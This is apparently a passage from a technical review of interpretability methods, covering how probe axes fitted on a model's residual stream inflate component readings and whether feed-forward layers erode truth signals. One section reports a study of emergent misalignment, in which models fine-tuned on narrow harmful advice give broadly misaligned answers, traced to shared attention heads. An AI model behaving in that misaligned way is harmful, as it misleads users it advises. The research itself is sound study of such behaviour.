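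Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, support the objection. When they replaced the activations of individual heads, only 43 of the 784 had a substantial effect on counting. But AttentionLens made most heads in layers 14 to 27 appear to predict the model's answer. Averaged over all heads, its top prediction matched that answer 40.5 per cent of the time.

Their alternative, HeadLens, trains one map per layer on the layer's full attention output, after the matrix that writes it to the stream, and applies that map to each head's part of the sum. No head has a map fitted to it alone, so a head that writes little about the answer tends to produce a weak or incoherent translation. The average match fell to 15.7 per cent, and the important heads stood out more clearly. On a score for words about colour and shape, the best head reached 5.8 times the average with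 HeadLens, compared with 2.8 times with AttentionLens. Both tools identified the same three heads in layer 26 as central to counting.

Che and colleagues call this the difference between "causal contribution" and "information existence". "Causal" is a little strong for HeadLens, which translates what a head writes, while the causal evidence comes from replacing the heads' activations. HeadLens also doesn't remove containment, because each layer's map was trained on a sum that includes every head in that layer. But 28 heads share each map, so a typical head has much less influence on it than it would have on a map of its own.

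### Fixed readouts

Axes that don't come from activations are most often built from the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Subtracting one token's row from another's gives a direction between the two tokens. A component's projection on this direction has no self term of the kind derived above, because the direction was not fitted on the component's output. The axis that Galeone and colleagues built from output weights is of this type.

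In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used the unembedding matrix to track correct answers through three models. At each layer, they converted the residual stream into token scores and subtracted the highest wrong token's score from the correct token's score. At the layer where they located visual integration, FFNs accounted for 82.1 per cent of the growth in this margin in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 68.2 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B and 47.6 per cent in PaliGemma-3B. They also describe these percentages as shares of the residual update. If the percentages compare only the sizes of the vectors, they don't show how far the FFNs moved the stream toward the correct answer.

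Activations still affect this measurement in two ways. A normalisation step rescales the stream by its overall size, which includes the FFN's output, and the strongest wrong token can change from layer to layer. Neither effect turns the axis toward the FFN's output, so neither recreates the self term.

However, a fixed readout covers only what the model is about to output. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed". Projections on the unembedding matrix can help explain that choice of word, but not how the model registered the toxicity. To study this, researchers need a toxicity probe, which again raises the question of containment.

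### Attribution to a probe score

Attribution methods estimate how much each component contributed to a chosen number, such as a probe's score. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score v·h with respect to h is v. Multiplying a component's direct contribution f by this gradient gives v·f, the component's projection onto the probe's axis v. If the axis contains the component, the attribution includes the self term.

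Removing the component and scoring the residual stream again with the same probe changes the score by −v·f, apart from any effect on later layers. This is the same number as before with its sign reversed, so the leakage problem remains. An independent check has to measure something else, such as the text the model produces.

#### Features behind a concept probe

Palit and colleagues' method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, fits a separate difference-of-means probe to each layer's residual stream at the last token of each prompt. It then approximates the FFNs with a cross-layer transcoder, which represents their outputs as sums of many small features, and traces which upstream features influence the probe's score on a given prompt. At the last token, the FFN outputs that these features approximate are summed into the activations used to fit the probe, so the probe contains those outputs.

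This suits Palit and colleagues' question of what made a concept detectable. They also traced which features influenced the next word, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Concept and layer | Original probe score | Score change without probe-only features | Next word changed | Score change without word-only features | Next word changed |
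|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 22 | 102.52 | −61.24 | 0% | −0.70 | 100% |
| Sentiment, 21 | 28.31 | −40.42 | 0% | +0.39 | 100% |
| Reasoning, 15 | −21.44 | +5.05 | 0% | +0.53 | 92% |
| Truthfulness, 14 | 41.87 | −12.03 | 25% | −0.03 | 100% |

The changes in the next word are measured without using the probe's score. The changes in the score itself are weaker evidence, because Palit and colleagues selected the probe-only features for their influence on it. These changes confirm that the attribution predicted the effect of removing the features, but they don't show that the features agree with a concept direction that exists independently of them. The paper's argument doesn't depend on such agreement.

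The separation between the two sets is least clear for truth. Removing the probe-only features changed the next word in a quarter of cases. Removing the features common to both traces lowered the probe's score by 38.94, about three times as much as removing the probe-only features did. In Llama-3.2-1B, the truth probe was right only 55.2 per cent of the time, and removing the probe-only features barely changed its score, so that model provides no real evidence of a separate truth circuit.

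Containment matters more for the choice of layers, which was based on where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply from one layer to the next. This was taken as the point where the model is actively building the concept direction. But each layer has its own probe, and the later probe contains what the latest block wrote. A steep rise can come from a block that lengthens the existing class difference or from one that adds a new difference at right angles to it. Either would count as building the direction, but what the second kind of block writes doesn't align with the earlier direction.

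#### Heads behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow harmful examples to behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on reckless financial tips and one on recommendations about extreme sports. To get a direction for each version, they averaged the residual stream at the output of layer 23 over the tokens of misaligned answers, then subtracted the average for aligned answers to the same 50 prompts.

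They then tested the 368 attention heads in earlier layers. For each head, they copied its output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the residual stream at the last prompt token turned toward the direction.

These heads also write at the answer tokens, so the direction includes those contributions. But the measurement is made before the answer begins. The two answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and the model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the last prompt token are identical for both. They cancel in the subtraction, and the direction therefore does not include what a head writes there. Containment can favour a head only to the extent that the head writes similar vectors in the prompt and in the answer.

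The ranking still depends on the direction, and so does the finding that three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. The versions share a base model, so a head could rank high in all of them just because its output is large. Two further tests don't use the direction, so they avoid this problem.

In one experiment, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model, then had each version answer nine other prompts. The share of answers that an AI judge rated as misaligned fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for the medical version, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent for the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent for the sports one. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, the share averaged 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 per cent, respectively. The medical result is the least certain, with a 95 per cent interval of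 1.7 to 20.2 points for the advantage over random heads.

The other test moved the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. On average, this recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. So the conclusion that these heads contribute to the behaviour and are partly interchangeable doesn't depend on the projection used to find them.

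#### FFNs behind a hallucination probe

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, fitted logistic probes on the residual stream after a block to detect closing sentences that the preceding text doesn't support. They traced contributions to the output of a layer-10 probe in Gemma-2-9B by multiplying gradients by activations. The layer-8 FFN pushed the output strongly toward "hallucinated", the layer-7 FFN pushed it less strongly in the same direction, and the layer-9 FFN pushed it strongly in the opposite direction. Other layers contributed very little. They call this late-layer activity, but these layers are late only relative to the probe, since they fitted probes on the same model as deep as layer 37.

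All three FFNs write into the stream that the probe was fitted on, so their attributions can include a self term. The choice of examples adds another upward push. O'Neill and colleagues averaged the attributions over the 100 examples with the highest probe scores. If p is one component's part of the score and q is the rest, then

cov(p, p + q) = var(p) + cov(p, q).

Selecting examples with a high total tends to select those with a high p, even if p and q are unrelated. The average also leaves out the faithful sentences, so it doesn't measure the difference between the classes. An FFN that wrote the same vector for every sentence could receive a large attribution without helping to separate the classes.

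The self term and the selection both tend to raise readings, so they may have inflated the positive values for layers 7 and 8. They don't readily explain the strong negative value for layer 9, although a constant output could explain it. The pattern was the same on three datasets, but the same FFNs are part of the axis each time.

The paper's other main results don't depend on these attributions. The probe's F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed hallucinations or false alarms, was 0.99 on news summaries and 0.75 on stories with logical contradictions. O'Neill and colleagues also added the probe direction to the activations of the smaller Gemma-2-2B as it wrote summaries. At the strongest positive setting, 86 per cent of the summaries contained hallucinations. At the strongest negative setting, 35 per cent did, but 84 per cent were repetitive, so the model had not simply become more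 accurate. This intervention changes the stream along the whole direction without changing individual FFNs, so the claim that a few FFNs produce the signal depends on the attributions.

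## Ways to exclude a component from the fit

A component can affect a later state of the residual stream in two ways. Its direct influence is the vector it adds, which remains a term in the sum that makes up that state. Its indirect influence is the change that vector causes in the outputs of later components, which take it as part of their input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues used this distinction in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) to study how a layer affects the model's next-word scores. For a probe, the relevant effect is on the state used to fit the axis. The four methods below differ in which kind of influence they remove and in how much they disturb the model.

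### Fitting the axis upstream

1. Record the stream just before the component writes. For the FFN of a standard block, this is g.
2. Fit the axis on g, using training pairs.
3. Project the component's contribution for held-out pairs onto that axis.

Like the item–rest correction, this method removes both kinds of influence. The same block's attention contribution stays in the fit, so the axis can measure the FFN without leakage, but not attention.

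The two-vector example shows the difference. Split m_g = (1, 0) into the class difference that enters the block, m_h = (0.2, 0.6), and the one that attention writes, m_a = (0.8, −0.6). The FFN's write is still m_f = (−0.4, 0.8). Fitting a difference-of-means axis at each of the three points in the block gives these readings:

| Axis fitted on | Incoming stream | Attention | FFN |
|---|---|---|---|
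| h, before attention | +0.63 | −0.32 | +0.63 |
| g, between attention and FFN | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| h′, after the FFN | +0.60 | 0 | +0.40 |

On the axis fitted on g, attention's reading of +0.80 is the sum of a cross term, m_h·m_a = −0.20, and a self term, |m_a|² = 1. On the axis fitted on h, the self term disappears and the reading is −0.20/0.63, or about −0.32. The pre frame corrects the FFN's reading but leaves attention's fully inflated, so comparing the two components on that axis favours attention. The axis fitted on h gives a fairer comparison because h contains neither component. It requires no extra recording, since h is the previous block's output.

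Excluding a component from the fit removes its self term but leaves open which earlier state to compare the component with. In the FFN column, the reading is +0.63 on the axis fitted on h and −0.40 on the axis fitted on g, although both axes exclude the FFN. The signs differ because the FFN reinforces the difference that entered the block (m_f·m_h = +0.40) and opposes the one that attention has just added (m_f·m_a = −0.80).

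### Subtracting the contribution from a later state

Sometimes the axis of interest is further downstream, for instance at the layer where truth is most readable. Subtraction seems to allow this:

1. Record the later state and the component's contribution for every training statement.
2. Subtract the contribution from the state.
3. Fit the axis on the result and project held-out contributions onto it.

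This removes the direct influence exactly but leaves the indirect influence in.

In the example, subtracting attention's write from the block's output leaves m_h + m_f = (−0.2, 1.4). Attention's reading on the resulting axis is −1.0/1.41, or −0.71, compared with −0.32 on the axis fitted before attention. The reading is more negative because of the FFN, which reads attention's output and may write a vector that opposes it. If so, the subtraction removes attention's write but keeps the FFN's response to it.

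A linear approximation shows which way the error can go. Let m_c be the class difference written by component c, let R·m_c be the response of later components to it, and let m₀ be everything else. The later state has the class difference

m₀ + m_c + R·m_c.

Subtracting c's contribution leaves m₀ + R·m_c. The numerator of c's reading is then

m_c·m₀ + m_c·(R·m_c).

Unlike the self term, the leftover term can be positive or negative. If later components amplify what c wrote, the term is positive and some of the inflation remains. If they cancel a fifth of what c wrote, the term is −0.2|m_c|², and the method makes c look more opposed to the axis than it is.

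Partial cancellation seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the contributions of whole layers across about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equal in length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

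When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This is good evidence that the next layer responds directly to that contribution, whereas a negative cosine alone could come from two layers responding oppositely to the same input. They also found that the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set. Because they measured whole contributions rather than differences between true and false statements, their results don't show which sign the leftover term has on a truth axis, but do make it unlikely that the term is generally zero.

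### Switching the component off

A more thorough method changes the forward pass itself:

1. Run the training statements with the component's contribution replaced by a fixed value, often zero.
2. Record the later state from these runs and fit the axis on it.
3. Run the held-out statements through the intact model and project the component's normal contribution onto the axis.

This removes both the direct and the indirect influence, but the axis now describes a model in an artificial condition. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that such interventions can produce combinations of activations that no input text could produce and that the model was not trained to handle.

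#### Self-repair

Removing a component often harms a model's output less than the component's direct effect would suggest, because changes in other parts of the computation offset the loss. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in the correct next word's score minus the change in the component's direct effect on that score. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

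GPT-2 Small uses three main attention heads to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes Mary's original lead of 2.57 over John by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects of the removals would suggest.

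On the same kind of task, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared models of different sizes after removing heads whose direct contributions added up to 0.5. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model restored about 0.55, more than it had lost. In the 12-billion-parameter version, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained lost. The larger model still responded to the removal, but less of its response produced a net recovery. Vicidomini's models have at most about three billion parameters, so strong compensation is a realistic concern for them, although the task is different.

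Some of this compensation occurs because later components stop opposing the removed one. Suppose one component adds 1 to a word's score and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that removing ten heads triggered 0.97 of self-repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the word the model is about to produce.

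In the linear approximation, switching c off removes both m_c and R·m_c and leaves m₀. The same response can therefore account for both the cancellation that remains in the data after subtraction and the self-repair that appears when c is switched off. If the approximation holds, the compensation doesn't bias the axis. The axis correctly describes what the other components would write without c, though the intact model never produces that state. Switching c off becomes unreliable as a method when the intervention is so abnormal that the later components no longer respond proportionally.

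Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on a task close to this report's subject, in which four models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the values of these neurons in steps, from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement in a minimal pair, and measured how later neurons and similar small units responded.

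Of the 81 later units tested, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and in 52 of these the response opposed the signal. The units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so this ratio may not hold for the whole network. Still, the roughly linear response is evidence against a backup that stays off until something fails. The response levelled off beyond the range of normal values.

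#### Choosing the replacement value

Setting a component to zero is easy, but zero may be far from any value the component normally takes. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on a random text removes a different amount of the true–false signal from each pair, an amount the researcher doesn't control. Replacing both values in a pair with their midpoint removes exactly the difference between them, and the midpoint lies between two values the model produced. For an FFN, this means replacing f in both sentences with (f_true + f_false)/2. Vicidomini uses the same kind of within-pair average to freeze parts of the FFN.

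The replacement also affects normalisation. Transformers rescale the residual stream before reading it, so shrinking the stream amplifies what remains. If a word's score is 10 and removing a component increases the scaling by 2 per cent, the score rises by 0.2 from this alone. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend either avoiding zero as a replacement or holding the normalisation fixed. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalisation, but they moved neurons toward their values for the opposite statement, which does not necessarily shrink the stream.

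#### Refitting or keeping the old axis

Refitting the axis after switching off a component measures something different from reading the changed stream on the original axis. Vicidomini switched off the FFNs in the three blocks after the layer where truth was most readable. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC at the end of those blocks rose from 0.712 to 0.815 with a refitted axis, but only to 0.757 with the original one. The true and false statements had become easier to separate, partly along a new direction.

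*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why a refitted probe can still recover a label after the original probe's direction is deleted. Suppose the stream contains the same label twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a refitted probe can recover the label perfectly from the second coordinate. In one small sequence model, Jiang deleted a probe's direction and refitted the probe, and accuracy went from 0.987 before the deletion to 0.988 after refitting.

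A component's reading on a refitted axis shows whether the component aligns with the direction that separates the statements after refitting, which may differ from the original direction. Reporting the cosine between the two axes shows how much the direction changed.

### Fitting axes at several depths

Instead of removing a component from one axis, a researcher can fit many axes and use only the ones that precede it:

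1. Fit axes at several blocks, both before and after the FFN.
2. Project the attention and FFN contributions of every block onto every axis.
3. Arrange the readings in a grid, with a row for each axis and a column for each component.
4. Discard every cell in which the component had already written when the stream reached the point where the axis was fitted.

An axis fitted on the output of block 12 can measure attention and the FFN from block 13 onward without leakage, because the activations used for the fit don't include those components' outputs. An axis fitted just before the FFN in block 12 can also measure that FFN without leakage, but not the attention in block 12, whose output is already in the activations. Starting at block 12 for both components would therefore let that attention's own output affect the axis used to measure it.

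Each remaining cell has the same protection as an upstream fit, and no part of the model has to be switched off. Vicidomini planned axes four blocks and two blocks before the layer where truth was most readable, at that layer, and two blocks after it.

The grid can also distinguish a property of a block from a property of the axis. If the FFN in block 17 starts to write against a stable truth direction, the change should appear at block 17 on every axis that captures this direction. If the change moves when the axis is fitted at a different block, it is a property of the axis. Vicidomini checked this logic on synthetic data, where a component built to change sign at a fixed block did so at that block on every axis.

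An axis in the grid may not capture truth at all if it is fitted at too early a layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, two early axes had cosines of only 0.049 and 0.079 with the axis at the most readable layer, and the readings on them were noise. The grid's cells are also not independent. Neighbouring axes can be nearly identical, so ten negative readings of the same FFN may be little more evidence than one.

### Recording the right vectors

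All four methods fail if the recorded vectors are not the ones added to the stream, so the sum check described earlier comes first. Vicidomini judges it by the median relative error over sentences and layers. The maximum is less useful because when a block adds almost nothing, dividing by the size of the change turns even a tiny absolute error into a large relative error.

The check requires 32-bit numbers because the stream can be much larger than what one block adds to it, and subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors magnifies the rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 500 are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to 500 gives 500. The check could then fail even when the researcher recorded the right vectors.

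The check can still pass if the labels "attention" and "FFN" are swapped, because a + f stays the same. In a standard block, checking separately that g − h equals a and h′ − g equals f would catch the swap.

#### Extra normalisation

The sum check failed at first on Gemma-2 because the model normalises each component's output. This step also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, so it can change a vector's direction as well as its length. Using the vector from before normalisation could therefore change the sign of a reading.

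Module names in the code are not a reliable guide to what is normalised. In Gemma-2, post_attention_layernorm normalises attention's output, but in Llama and Qwen it normalises the FFN's input. Vicidomini identifies the Gemma-2 arrangement by its normalisation both before and after the FFN.

Jiang points out that for Pythia models, the last entry in the library's standard list of hidden states has already passed through the final normalisation, unlike the earlier entries. A probe fitted on that entry is therefore not directly comparable with a contribution recorded inside the last block. Jiang avoids the problem by using the same code to capture the stream for both probing and intervening.

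#### Parallel blocks

In some models, including Microsoft's Phi-2, attention and the FFN both read h, and the model adds their outputs together:

h′ = h + a + f.

The model then has no state that includes the attention output a but not the FFN output. "Before the FFN" can mean h, the FFN's input, or h + a, which a researcher can compute but which never occurs in the model. Vicidomini uses h + a for the pre frame. This excludes the FFN, but a negative reading on this axis can't be the FFN's response to the same block's attention output, because the FFN doesn't receive that output.

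Subtraction is cleaner here than in a standard block because attention and the FFN don't read each other's output. Subtracting attention's write gives h′ − a = h + f, and subtracting the FFN's gives h′ − f = h + a, so neither result depends on the write that was subtracted.

#### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single FFN with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts, and the layer adds their outputs with different weights. The sum enters the stream as one vector, so all the methods above apply to the layer as a whole. IBM's Granite models also multiply the attention and FFN outputs by a constant before adding them to the stream. Once Vicidomini included this constant, the median error was 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

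Routing can send the true and false sentences of a pair to different experts. The reading is then harder to interpret, because the difference in f reflects a change of function as well as a change of input. Vicidomini suggests that this could weaken the readings in Granite, but did not test it. Counting how often both sentences of a pair use the same experts would be a direct check. Excluding the layer from the fit doesn't solve this problem, because routing affects the contribution being measured, not the axis.

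### A working procedure

The choice of axis should follow from the question, and it's best to make it before looking at any readings.

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| How much of the separation after this block did each component supply? | Class gaps of h, a and f on the axis fitted on h′ |
| Did the FFN write with or against the difference in the state it read? | FFN reading on the axis fitted on g, or on h in a parallel block |
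| Did attention write with or against the difference in the state it read? | Attention reading on the axis fitted on h |
| Do later components maintain an earlier truth direction? | Their readings on the earlier axis |
| Is truth still readable without the component? | AUC of a refitted axis with the component switched off |
| Does the original direction still work without the component? | AUC of the original axis with the component switched off |

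For a reading of a single component, the steps are then:

1. Run the sum check in 32-bit precision and confirm which vector belongs to which component.
2. Keep both sentences of each pair on the same side of the train–test split.
3. Fit the chosen axis on the training pairs and use a permutation test to confirm that it separates held-out statements. If it doesn't, the readings on it mean little.
4. Project the held-out contributions and report the class gap, d′ and the exact point at which the axis was fitted.
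5. Report the reading on the axis fitted on h′ next to it, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice of axis.
6. Repeat the measurement on one or two earlier axes. If the sign changes, compare the directions of the axes before drawing a conclusion about the component.

None of these axes can show whether the model's answers depend on a component. Testing that requires intervening on the component and measuring the model's behaviour, ideally with a control for how the components were chosen. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that write toward the correct answer when they read the relevant passage in a long text. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its score on a retrieval test from 0.401 to zero.

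That result could have been circular, since removing heads chosen for raising the answer's score might lower that score regardless of what else the heads do. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that contributed just as strongly to the answer but drew mainly on other parts of the text. Performance stayed close to normal, so a large projection onto the answer direction did not by itself make a head important for the task.

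## Whether feed-forward layers write against truth

When Vicidomini excluded the FFN from the fit, its reading next to the peak (the layer where truth was most readable) was negative in all seven dense models, meaning those without mixture-of-experts layers. Its d′ ranged from −0.41 to −1.43. The claim that FFNs erode truth needs more than this negative sign. The full argument has four steps:

1. The FFN's reading is negative on an axis that excludes the FFN.
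2. A negative reading means that the stream loses truth signal, and not that the signal moves to another direction.
3. The FFN causes this loss.
4. The FFN does this to truth in particular, and not to whatever the stream happens to carry.

### Negative readings without any loss

A negative reading can come from a rotation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the FFN rotated a class difference of (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) without shortening it, yet the FFN's reading on the old axis was −0.40.

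A negative d′ can also come from the FFN shrinking the whole stream equally. Suppose the FFN writes f = −0.1g, where g is the current stream. If the true statements project to 1, 3 and 5 and the false ones to −2, 0 and 2, the FFN's own projections are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 for the true statements and 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for the false ones. The new stream is the old one multiplied by 0.9, so the AUC is still 8/9, even though the FFN's class gap of −0.3 and d′ of −1.5 look like strong opposition to truth. The d′ would also be −1.5 if the FFN shrank the stream by 1 or 50 per cent, because d′ ignores scale.

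So the large negative d′ values don't show that truth became harder to read. That takes an intervention.

### Switching off the FFNs or attention

Vicidomini zeroed the FFN contributions in the three blocks after the peak, then refitted the truth axis at the end of those blocks and measured its AUC on held-out statements from CounterFact, a dataset of facts paired with false alternatives. A second run switched off attention instead. Switching off both would leave the stream unchanged across the three blocks, so the AUC at the entrance gives that result without another run.

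| Model | Neither running | Attention only | FFNs only | Both running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.738 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.531 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.847 | 0.593 | 0.740 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.536 | 0.574 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.616 | 0.664 | 0.527 | 0.555 |
| Phi-2 | 0.694 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.655 |
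| Granite-1B | 0.662 | 0.682 | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| Granite-3B | 0.682 | 0.701 | 0.581 | 0.570 |

Switching off the FFNs raised the AUC in all nine models. Vicidomini reports gains of 0.019 to 0.211 in the text, but the smallest gain in the table is 0.053, for Qwen2.5-3B.

The four conditions also show that the FFNs lowered the AUC by an average of 0.115 when attention was running and 0.122 when it was off. They lowered it in all nine models both times, so the effect doesn't depend on how attention reacts to the missing FFNs. This is good evidence that the FFNs in these blocks cause the fall in AUC.

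The AUC has to fall somewhat after the peak, since the peak is by definition the layer with the highest AUC. But with the FFNs off, the AUC ended up 0.015 to 0.062 above the peak. Some of these margins are within the sampling error of about 0.022 for a single AUC, though all nine are positive.

#### What the fall in AUC means

The AUC here is measured along a single singular vector, which follows the largest difference whether or not that difference concerns truth. An FFN can therefore lower the AUC without removing any truth signal. In the earlier example of an FFN whose differences alternate in sign, the singular vector turned away from a class difference that was still intact. Switching off such an FFN would restore the AUC, although the FFN had only added a larger difference.

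Burial is plausible at a full stop, where the model prepares the next sentence and the two statements in a pair may call for different continuations. A logistic probe at the end of the three blocks would help test for burial, because it can ignore large differences that don't help separate the classes. If the probe's AUC fell as much as the single axis's did, burial would be a poor explanation.

When read on the original axis, switching off the FFNs raised the AUC of Qwen2.5-1.5B to only 0.757, an increase less than half as large as on a refitted axis. The rest of the gain on the refitted axis depended on a new direction, so switching off the FFNs did more than restore a signal they had been erasing.

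Vicidomini fitted the original axis on a stream that included the FFNs' writes, so the axis depends on them. For a difference-of-means axis, this makes the test conservative. In the rotation example, the axis after the write is (0.6, 0.8), and the class gap on it is 1 with the FFN running and 0.6 without it, so a pure rotation would make the FFN look helpful. If switching off the FFN widens the gap, the FFN must have shortened the class difference.

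The increase from 0.712 to 0.757 is therefore some evidence of a real loss, but AUC can also rise when the spread within each class falls. Containment has the opposite effect here because a singular-vector axis tilts toward any large differences the FFN writes, including those unrelated to truth. Switching off the FFN then removes unwanted variation along the axis. Reporting the class gap and the spread separately would show which effect was larger.

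### Removing one direction from the write

Vicidomini's more targeted intervention splits the FFN's write into two parts. For a truth axis v of length one,

f = (v·f)v + f⊥,

where the first term is parallel to the axis and f⊥ is orthogonal to it. The experiment removed one part from the FFN of a single block, let the rest of the model run, and measured AUC further downstream on an axis fitted before the intervention. A control removed the part of the write along a random direction. Vicidomini did this for three blocks in each of six models.

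Removing the parallel part raised the AUC in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction changed it by −0.0001 on average and never by more than 0.001. Vicidomini concludes that the erosion is real and causal but small, and that it doesn't explain most of the decline after the peak.

The reported p-value of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ is calculated as if the 18 cases were independent coin tosses, but they come from six models, with three neighbouring blocks from each. If each model is counted once, even six successes out of six would give a one-sided p-value of 1/64, or about 0.016. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

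#### What the split can establish

Vicidomini argues that the test separates rotation from erosion because an orthogonal write can't change the projection on the axis. This is true of an entirely orthogonal write, but rotating a class difference without changing its length also requires a component parallel to the axis. To rotate (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the FFN has to write −0.4 along the old axis and 0.8 orthogonal to it.

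The result therefore depends on which axis is used to split the write. Vicidomini describes a single axis, which suggests that the downstream axis is used both to split the write and to measure the gap. In the rotation example, removing the part of the write parallel to (0.6, 0.8) lowers the gap on that axis from 1 to 0.6. If so, removal should do harm under a pure rotation, and the observed benefit counts against one, subject to the earlier reservation about spread.

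If the split had instead used the axis from before the write, removing the parallel part could help even if the write were a pure rotation. In this example, removing the −0.4 leaves a class difference of (1, 0.8) and raises the gap on the downstream axis from 1 to 1.24, even though the rotation lost nothing.

#### The orthogonal part

At the block just after the peak, removing the orthogonal part lowered the AUC by 0.021 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.033 in OLMo-2-1B and 0.030 in TinyLlama-1.1B. In Granite-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2, removing it left the AUC unchanged or raised it slightly.

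The orthogonal part of the FFN's output has no direct effect on the axis used for the split, so Vicidomini infers that later blocks convert it back into signal along that axis. If so, the FFN writes something the rest of the model uses, and it would be wrong to call it an eraser.

The inference is reasonable, but containment exaggerates the harm. The downstream axis was fitted on a stream that included the later blocks' responses to the orthogonal write, so it partly measures those responses, and removing the write removes them too. An axis fitted on the stream before the FFN would give a fairer estimate of how much the rest of the model depends on the orthogonal write.

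#### The random direction

The random-direction control removes almost nothing. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/2,048 of a write's squared length on average. Removing it also barely affects the truth axis, because the two directions are nearly orthogonal. The control would therefore show a change close to zero whatever the FFN is doing.

A stricter control would remove a direction along which the FFN writes as much as along the truth axis. This would show whether the benefit depends on truth or on removing a sizeable part of what the FFN writes. Determining whether the FFN treats truth differently from other properties would also require measuring what it does to those properties.

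### Which part of the FFN is responsible

In most of these models, the FFN computes two long vectors from its input, a gate q and a value u. It multiplies them entry by entry and passes the result through a final matrix. The gate controls how much of each entry of u reaches that matrix.

The difference between a true and a false statement can be divided between the two exactly. For one entry,

q₁u₁ − q₂u₂ = (q₁ − q₂)ū + q̄(u₁ − u₂),

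where ū and q̄ are the averages within the pair. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.5 and the values are 2 and 1, the difference is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. The gate accounts for 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of it and the value for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

Vicidomini tested the gate and the value separately by freezing one at a time. This meant replacing the vector at the last token of both sentences in a pair with its average over the pair, in the same three blocks. The FFN still ran, but the frozen vector was the same for the true sentence and the false one. The table shows the change in the refitted axis's AUC, next to the gain from switching the FFNs off.

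| Model | Gate frozen | Value frozen | FFNs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.040 | +0.089 | +0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.008 | +0.064 | +0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.028 | +0.123 | +0.193 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.056 | +0.122 | +0.107 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.045 | +0.114 | +0.109 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.032 | +0.068 | not reported |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.113 | +0.103 | +0.211 |

Freezing the value helped at least twice as much as freezing the gate in six of the seven models. TinyLlama is the exception, although one passage in the paper says the value mattered more in every model. Vicidomini had expected the gate to matter more, reasoning that changing which neurons open would switch the stream toward predicting the next word.

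The freezing experiment also strengthens the evidence that the FFNs cause the fall in AUC. Setting a whole FFN to zero creates an unnatural state, which could explain part of the gain. This is less of a concern when the value is frozen at its within-pair average. In Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B, freezing the value alone raised AUC slightly more than setting the whole FFNs to zero.

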